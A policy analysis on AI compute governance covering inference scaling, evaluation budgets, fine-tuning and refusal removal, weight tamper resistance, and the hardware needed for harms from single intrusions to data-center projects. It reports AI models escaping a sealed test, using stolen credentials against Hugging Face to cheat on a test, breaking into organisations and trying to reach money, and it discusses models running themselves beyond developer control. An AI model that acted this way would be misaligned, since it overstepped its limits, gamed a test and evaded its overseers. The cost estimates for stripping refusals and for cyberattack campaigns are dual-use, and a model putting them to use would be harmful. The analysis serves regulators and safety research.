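Caparelli Piochi argues that agents can use far more compute for inference than was used to train the model. This is possible for all of a popular model's users combined, but a single user's inference takes much less compute than training. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so a job of 1 billion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the model took about 90,000 times as much. An authority that looked for large amounts of inference would therefore not notice one person using a lot of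 compute on one task.

### Whether costly inference makes stolen weights less valuable

More reassuringly, Ord also argues that if a model performs well only with a lot of inference, a thief who has its weights still has to pay for that inference. At the scale of a commercial service, inference would account for most of the total cost, so theft would save relatively little. Users of open-weight models would likewise have to buy the computation themselves. The number of copies that can run also falls, because if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

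The Forethought essay of February 2025 said that inference scaling clearly reduces the value of weights. In October, Ord wrote that it would only "somewhat" reduce their value, and added an exception for someone who wants a few very good answers, such as information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can easily afford heavy inference on a handful of questions, so more models become good enough for their purpose.

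Falling prices weaken the argument further, but how much depends on whether the user is tied to one set of weights. If costs fell 73-fold a year, as Ruiloba Portilla estimated, then in about 13 months a task that needs 100 times the usual inference would cost no more than an ordinary task does today. At the lower estimate of 27-fold, this would take 17 months.

A thief with one stolen model would not benefit from most of this fall in cost, because much of it comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computation. The thief's costs would fall mainly through cheaper chips and better software for running the model. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, chips alone would take about 13 years to offset a hundredfold increase in inference computation. Better software would shorten this, but probably not to one year.

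High computing requirements for inference may therefore limit large-scale use of a particular stolen model for some years. They limit large-scale use of open-weight models as a group much less, because users can switch to a more efficient release every few months. In either case, they do almost nothing to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

### Why a test at one budget can understate a model

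Before a developer releases a model, testers check it for dangerous capabilities, and they have to decide how many tokens it may use. If they use a fixed budget and users later run the model with a larger one, the test results no longer describe the model in use. *The Inference Gap* calls this problem evaluation staleness. Its example is a hacking agent whose underlying model passes safety tests at the standard budget. Once someone lets the model run code, search the web and try one attack after another, it may be able to do what the tests had ruled out.

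AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports experiments in which AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

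AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 2 million could call it nearly harmless, while a determined user could make it succeed half the time by using more tokens, without changing its weights.

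The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task models can handle. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models in its July 2026 analysis, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI used up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more.

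More recent results show that better models matter at least as much as larger budgets. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved more challenges on real software than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs cost substantially less at the same assumed price per token. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a harder simulated network, with their safeguards switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Repeated attempts can greatly increase the overall chance of success when each attempt has a small chance, but they help little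 when that chance is close to zero.

A licensing authority can afford larger tests, at least for now. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Testing would cost more if testers had to run the longest tasks to billions of tokens, and AISI is looking for ways to predict those results from cheaper runs.

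Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, and that testers use that budget. This would work for hosted access, where the provider controls the limit, but not for open-weight models, because anyone who runs the weights can set any budget they can pay for.

Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. Testers need to ask the second question about models with published weights. An authority deciding whether to allow publication would have to estimate those resources years ahead, because the weights will remain available while computation gets cheaper. The authority could test the model at several computation budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the highest measured score is only a minimum for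 what the model will be able to do after publication.

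## Modification after release

People can change a finished model or build software around it. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them to add a skill or to remove the model's refusals. Someone who can only send the model text can still connect it to tools, a memory and a program that keeps it working on a task. These changes usually take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run.

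### What fine-tuning costs

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 32 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens, about as much text as 10,000 books. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

- fine-tuning run: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^9, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. At that rate, the 16 chips would finish this run in under three and a half hours, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $110.

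The memory for fine-tuning can be harder to obtain than the computing power. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 GB, which fits in one server with eight H100s. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters but 1 trillion in total needs 16 TB. People modifying a model can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter, because only the adapter then needs gradients and optimizer state.

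### Which rules would cover the run

The example run falls far below every limit on modification in the EU's guidelines, MIRI's proposed treaty and California's vetoed bill.

| Rule | Limit on the modification | Multiple of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty: approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 52 |
| EU guidelines: model without systemic risk, training compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 |
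| MIRI's treaty: ban on larger post-training runs | 10^23 FLOP | 520 |
| EU guidelines: model trained with 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 17,000 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 160,000 |

The EU figures come from guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

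Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the same as the original training. To meet the criterion, a modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Kimi K2.5 was probably trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so its modifier would need more than about 10 trillion.

The European Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A modifier whose changes qualify usually has to document only those changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties for such models.

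The original developer could also exploit fine-tuning by training a model to just below a threshold, then continuing on general text and calling the second stage fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Biden's executive order counted fine-tuning compute. They recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they estimated that fine-tuning significantly improves performance, by about 2%, at 14.4%. The EU's guidelines largely prevent this relabeling by telling providers to track a model's cumulative training compute throughout its life.

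MIRI's limit is aimed at existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with published weights. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could fine-tune a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 520 billion tokens. That limit would restrict a company trying to make an old model much better at everything, but it allows more than enough compute to teach the model one skill.

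### Measuring what a modification adds

A few percent on a test of programming is hard to compare with a few percent on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
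2. Measure the score of the same model with the modification.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unmodified model would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the modification helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

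Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They calculated gains from other researchers' published results, including these:

| Modification | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Inference per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
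| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | Over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Training a checker to choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent software (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |

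Most of these figures are lower bounds, because each comes from a case where a small modified model beat a larger unmodified one. Where no such pair existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. In one case, a better way of training a checker raised a mathematics score by 8 points, while a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the estimated gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8-fold. The same assumption gives a 1.2-million-fold gain for Minerva on one mathematics test when the model also takes a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

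The gains from modifying a model after release are also narrow. More training compute improves a model at almost everything, but learning to use a calculator helps only with calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos report that researchers generally think fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing abilities. This limitation may not matter to someone who wants a model to have one dangerous skill.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model while adding little to the training compute counted toward a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, and a user fine-tunes it with another 0.1% of that compute, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP. If the fine-tuning improves performance as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, the model now performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP on the tasks that the fine-tuning covered.

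The figures from 2023 probably overstate what an outsider could add to a model today, because developers now teach models to use tools and reason step by step before releasing them. Ruiloba Portilla cites a later estimate of a tenfold gain on three tests from reasoning training, but this too is mostly something developers do themselves. Still, developers cannot include every specialised skill, and outsiders can apply each new technique to weights that are already public.

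### Software that changes no weights

An agent needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, that repeatedly sends the model its task, carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results. This program does no training, so it adds nothing to a count of training compute. In MIRI's draft, the definition of methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes prompting and other methods that do not change a model's parameters. According to Ansari, the American, European and British thresholds do not address inference either.

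In an example from the 2023 review, the LATS agent software let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train. Some of the gain came from extra computation, because the software used about 80 times the normal inference compute to try many partial solutions and learn from failures.

Simple software may now provide most of the benefit. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply once a model can run commands, read and write files and consult a file of notes, and that further features add little. The study does not test this hypothesis. It cites Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal program with which a model reportedly solved about 74% of tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

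*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that elaborate additions to an agent's software, such as search trees, separate planning and execution, and teams of workers, often made strong models worse at machine-learning engineering. The study suggests that training has replaced much of what this software used to do. DeepSeek's preview versions of V4 did hardly better in a plain coding agent than in a chat, but the final versions, which had much more training as coding agents, did clearly better. If that explanation is right, someone modifying a weak agent would often gain more from fine-tuning the model than from writing more complicated software.

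Small changes to an agent's instructions can help on unfamiliar tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical sets of instructions for one agent. The revised set raised average scores in all four set-ups on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but results on command-line tasks were mixed. The improvements also came with higher token use, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra inference. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that few studies directly measure how much of an agent's gain comes from the software and how much from the model.

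Agent software does not seem to weaken refusals much by itself. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of six frontier models in four configurations, which found only small effects on measured safety once the test format was the same.

### Removing refusals

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes much less compute than teaching it a skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. Each step updates the weights once from a small batch of text. At the batch size used in the paper's tests, 300 steps process about 10 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, this takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the example run and 1/50,000 of MIRI's limit.

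Removing a model's safeguards teaches it nothing new, so the compute-equivalent gain on an ordinary test would be about 1. The model becomes more dangerous because users can reach abilities that the developer had blocked. A tester can anticipate the result by examining the model with its safeguards off, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model but can leave those on a provider's platform in place. Those platform controls don't apply to someone running a private copy.

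### Making weights resist modification

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents on biology that someone could misuse. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version used a small language model to restore harmless documents in the last stage. Running such a filter took less than 1% of the training compute.

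The researchers measured the result with a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

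The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. At the end, the filtered models still substantially resisted learning it, and they had lasted more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer could remove it by accident. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

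The filtered models still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, and combining it with filtering worked best against most attacks. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much help the model gives.

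The experiment also does not show what a more determined modifier could do. The 305 million tokens were about one 1,800th of the original training data, and the example run uses three times as many. The models were small, and the test measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a dangerous project requires. Filtering should also work best for knowledge found mainly in certain documents. A developer probably could not filter out hacking ability without losing much of a model's programming skill.

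Teaching the models false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the test.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on testing defences more thoroughly. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell which defences are promising because researchers use different attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards improve a model's basic safety but leave the harmful knowledge from pre-training in place.

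An advantage of filtering for a licensing authority is that developers do it before or during training, when the authority has the most influence. The authority could make filtering a condition of permission to publish, but it could do nothing about models already published without it.

### Who should answer for a modified model

Most people who modify models do so for ordinary reasons. The legal scholar Hacker notes that businesses and institutions adapt general-purpose models for finance, education, medicine and industrial engineering. The Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. Regulators who had to license every $110 fine-tuning run would also have far too many people to oversee.

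Lowering the compute limit would not separate harmful modifications from useful ones. Removing refusals can take a hundredth of the compute that a hospital might use to train a model on its own records. A limit low enough to cover refusal removal would also require the hospital to get a licence. This is a strong reason not to license modifiers by compute, but it is not evidence that their modifications are harmless.

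The EU's guidelines leave some uncertainty about who is responsible below the one-third mark. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. On this reading, a company that publishes weights could be responsible for modifications it never hears about. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model for customers is in a better position because it keeps the weights and can check both the training data and the result.

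An authority could instead ask the original developer to test the worst modifications before releasing the model. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. However, OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model, and its researchers could try only the methods known at the time.

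Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for later methods, so that protections begin before a model reaches a level testers consider dangerous. If the authority expected later modifications to bring a gain of 5, it would have to examine models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP to catch those that might later perform like 10^25 FLOP models on some task. These would include Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. A gain of 20 would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The right size for the buffer is unknown, because Davidson and colleagues could not determine how much modifications add when combined, or how the gains change as models get larger.

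## Which harms need one copy and which need a data center

Someone who has a dangerous model's weights may still need a lot of hardware to do serious harm, depending on the harm. A copy here means one instance of the model working on one task, and a server can run many copies from a single set of weights in its memory. A person who wants help with a weapon needs one copy, while a state that wanted to replace its intelligence analysts would need tens of thousands. Under the lighter regime, only price and supply limit how many copies anyone runs.

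### How many copies a training run could power

By the rules of thumb, the compute of a training run is enough to process three times as many tokens as the developer trained the model on. This gives:

- copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (tokens per second per copy × seconds of use)

Training a model on 20 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 60 trillion tokens with it. At 50 tokens a second, one copy generates about 389 million tokens in 90 days, so the same compute could run about 154,000 copies for that period. Reflection pre-trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and that much compute could run about 184,000 copies for 90 days.

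These figures count only the text that the copies write. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, and most tasks involve more reading than writing. Epoch AI models general use as 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, which would reduce the 154,000 copies to about 17,000. One of its settings for agents, 25,000 tokens read per 1,000 written, would reduce them to about 5,900. A system that stores text it has already processed can avoid some of this work.

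Forethought cites a much higher 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies. That estimate counts the chips' full capacity, and a developer's chips can do far more computation in 90 days than one pre-training run requires. Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning, enough to fill 146 racks. If each rack generated the 400,000 tokens a second that Epoch AI estimates for the older GB200, the racks could run about 1.2 million copies on short tasks.

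Private machines are at the other extreme. The pair of Mac Studios that ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 15 tokens a second would take about 127,000 years to generate 60 trillion tokens.

| Group | Examples | Copies | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-copy harms | Help with a weapon, one intrusion | One or a few, for hours or weeks | A large desktop or a rented server |
| Campaign harms | Mass fraud, thousands of intrusions | Hundreds to thousands, for days or weeks | One to about 20 servers |
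| Data-center harms | Automating AI research, replacing a state's analysts | Around 100,000, for months | Tens to hundreds of racks |

### One copy against a company network

The strongest evidence about single intrusions comes from AISI's December 2026 test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

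GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even at that rate an attacker would rarely need more than two or three attempts.

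Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

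AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a good guide to what someone could do if they had the weights and had removed the refusals, but not to what an OpenAI customer could do.

Judging by the cost figures, such an attack probably would not need a data center. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, $429 buys at most 8.6 million output tokens. Two Mac Studios could generate that many in under a week if Astra were about the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. Astra may be larger, and a desktop would also take a long time to process long contexts.

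These models still often fail against harder targets. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the next category up. But progress has been fast. According to AISI, the first model to complete its older, weakly defended network was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking.

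### One copy in a biology laboratory

Help with a biological weapon would take even less computation, but the evidence that such help works is weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that model the steps for producing a virus, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

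Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Across all tasks combined, AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

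A hardware shortage would have made no difference to these participants. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which two Mac Studios could generate in about 26 hours. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. They lacked practical skill and the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

AI helps novices far more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may add much more to digital analysis than to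 laboratory work.

Both trials tested novices, but the review suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio rated the current risk that the model would substantially enable a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, and as low but with substantial uncertainty for new kinds.

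### Campaigns with many copies

A campaign repeats the same work against many victims. One attempt at AISI's older network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Ten thousand attempts would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most would fail against a comparable network, since GLM-5.2 got only part of the way through AISI's, but an attacker who doesn't care which companies are hit can look for weaker networks.

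The number of copies depends on how quickly the attacker wants to finish. Suppose a leaked model needs 15.4 hours per network, like GPT-6.2 Astra, and a criminal group wants to attack 10,000 networks:

- over a month: 10,000 × 15.4 ÷ 720, or about 214 copies
- within a day: 10,000 × 15.4 ÷ 24, or about 6,400 copies

The $500,000 server in WEKA and Nebius's test handled 512 coding sessions at once. If hacking sessions were similar, the slower campaign would need one such server and the faster one would need 13. Attackers have reason to hurry because defenders who notice the early victims can warn the rest.

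Fraud by text message takes less computing power. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens in each of a million conversations, the total of 10 billion tokens would cost $40,000 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.6, and 77 copies could generate them in a month. Fraudsters would need thousands of copies only if they made thousands of phone calls at once. Cheap inference would also do little to get them the bank accounts they need to receive the money.

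Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, thinks it is probably inevitable that attackers will train open or general models for cheap attacks, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. He expects fear of American retaliation to keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure. That fear will probably restrain governments more than criminals who are hard to identify.

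Under the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, a group could run only about 22 agents outside monitored facilities, even if each chip matched the newer H200's measured rate of 1.4 agents. Those agents could still carry out about 1,000 attacks a month. The limit would make the campaign roughly ten times slower than it would be with unregulated hardware, but would not prevent it.

### Work that fills a data center

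Some harms take as much sustained work as a very large organisation does. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output. If their model was the same size as the one in the training example, that month's use took as much compute as the example's whole training run.

The hardware needed for 154,000 copies depends on the length of their contexts. At 400,000 tokens a second per rack, they would fill about 20 racks. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second on short requests and only 500 million on requests with 128,000 tokens of input. If throughput per rack fell by the same factor of 40, the copies would need almost 800 racks. At $4 million per rack, the hardware would cost between $80 million and $3 billion.

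A government replacing its analysts would probably be nearer the higher figure, because analysts read long documents. Running continuously for 90 days, 154,000 copies would work as many hours as about 650,000 full-time employees, although nobody knows how many of those hours would replace an analyst's. Even at long contexts, the copies would use only about 1.5% of the capacity of the GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. A wealthy state could buy that much on the open market, but a criminal group would struggle to pay for it or hide it.

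Competition for chips may make such projects more expensive. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them has been growing 3.4-fold, and it expects the price of running large models to rise. Its demand figures are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that the first models to match people at a job might cost more to run than the people cost to employ. Governments would then have some time to study these models before anyone could afford to use them widely. These costs would not deter someone who needs only a few million tokens.

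Automating AI research is the data-center harm that worries people in the industry most. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 noting that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. Those companies already have the weights and the data centers, so theft and unrestricted hardware sales would make little difference to them. A training licence could make a difference, because automated researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a company would need permission to use the results in a large new model. But the automated researchers could also find ways to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

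### Models that run themselves without permission

A model might obtain hardware and keep itself running against its developer's wishes, or after a user had started it and stopped supervising it. This case doesn't fit any one group because the number of copies could grow. If every copy earned twice its running costs each month, the number would double monthly, and one copy would become 154,000 after about 17 months.

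Recent incidents show that models can already do parts of this. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a hacking test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and further security flaws to enter part of its production systems. The commentary *OpenAI's Lab Leak* notes that they used a substantial amount of inference over several days before anyone noticed. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety. One of the models had tried to access money without permission.

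OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but they were trying to cheat on a test, not to survive. They presumably kept running on OpenAI's own chips, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew about the attack. To run beyond its developer's control, a model would need a copy of its weights on somebody else's hardware.

The best models are so large that they would have difficulty running themselves on hacked computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1,400 GB at 4 bits, so on home computers it would have to split itself across at least 44 gaming GPUs. Each token would pass through all of them in turn. If every step over the internet took 50 milliseconds, one token would take 2.2 seconds and a 50,000-token problem about 30 hours. Hacked servers would be much faster, but their owners are more likely to notice that someone is using expensive chips.

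Paying for hardware is easier to hide but requires an income. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $11,500 a month. A model selling legitimate services would compete with companies that run similar models far more cheaply in large batches, so it would probably have to steal, defraud people or find a human backer. It would also need someone's identity to open accounts, at least with providers that check.

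These obstacles shrink as smaller models become more capable. At 4 bits, Beam takes up about 250 GB and fits on one $9,500 desktop. A model with published weights also doesn't have to escape, because any user can install it on a rented server, give it some money and tell it to keep going. Breaking into systems now looks easier for a model than supporting itself for months. The doubling in the example depends entirely on a model being able to support itself that long, and the July incidents, which lasted days, give little evidence that one could.

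### Where training control still has an effect

If a licence keeps a developer from training a dangerous model, nobody can use that model for any of these harms, however much hardware they own. Preventing both the theft and the publication of a trained model's weights stops everyone except the developer from using it. Training control therefore works best before the weights exist, and it is the only control in the lighter regime that could limit single-copy harms.

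Once a model's weights are out, a training licence has no further effect on someone who needs only one copy. For campaigns, letting inference hardware spread freely gives up a limit that could have slowed attackers considerably. Replacing a workforce remains too expensive for almost everyone except governments and large companies, though not because of the licence. The licence still limits automated AI research to some extent, as long as the results require large training runs.

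The boundaries between the groups will also move. Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 27-fold a year. At that rate, work that needs 154,000 copies today would cost as much in a year as 5,700 copies do now, which a well-funded criminal campaign could afford. Someone who could use only a single stolen model would have to wait much longer for the same drop in cost.

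## Rules triggered by how widely a model is used

Some harms grow with the number of copies of a model running, and extra computation can make a finished model more capable, so regulators have reason to consider use as well as training. A deployment-scale trigger is a rule that applies because of how widely a model is used, measured by its users, revenue or total inference. Few services have tens of millions of users, so such a rule, like a training threshold, can be limited to a few large companies, which Caputo (2025) notes can best bear the burden.

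A trigger based on how widely a model is used places duties on the model's provider, not on its customers. Use-based regulation instead sets rules for particular applications of AI. For example, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required many companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring and lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill might have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

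### Counting users and customers

A company that runs a model for other people can easily count its users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. The definition excludes people who only read text the model wrote, because including them would soon mean counting everyone on the internet. Providers would count the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. If a service needs no account, they would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

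Harms that build up through ordinary use grow with the number of users. A chatbot that favours one side of a political question could shift public opinion over millions of conversations, even if each one has little effect. However, the EU's rules on reach apply to individual models, so a company could evade them by splitting its traffic among slightly different versions, each below the user limit.

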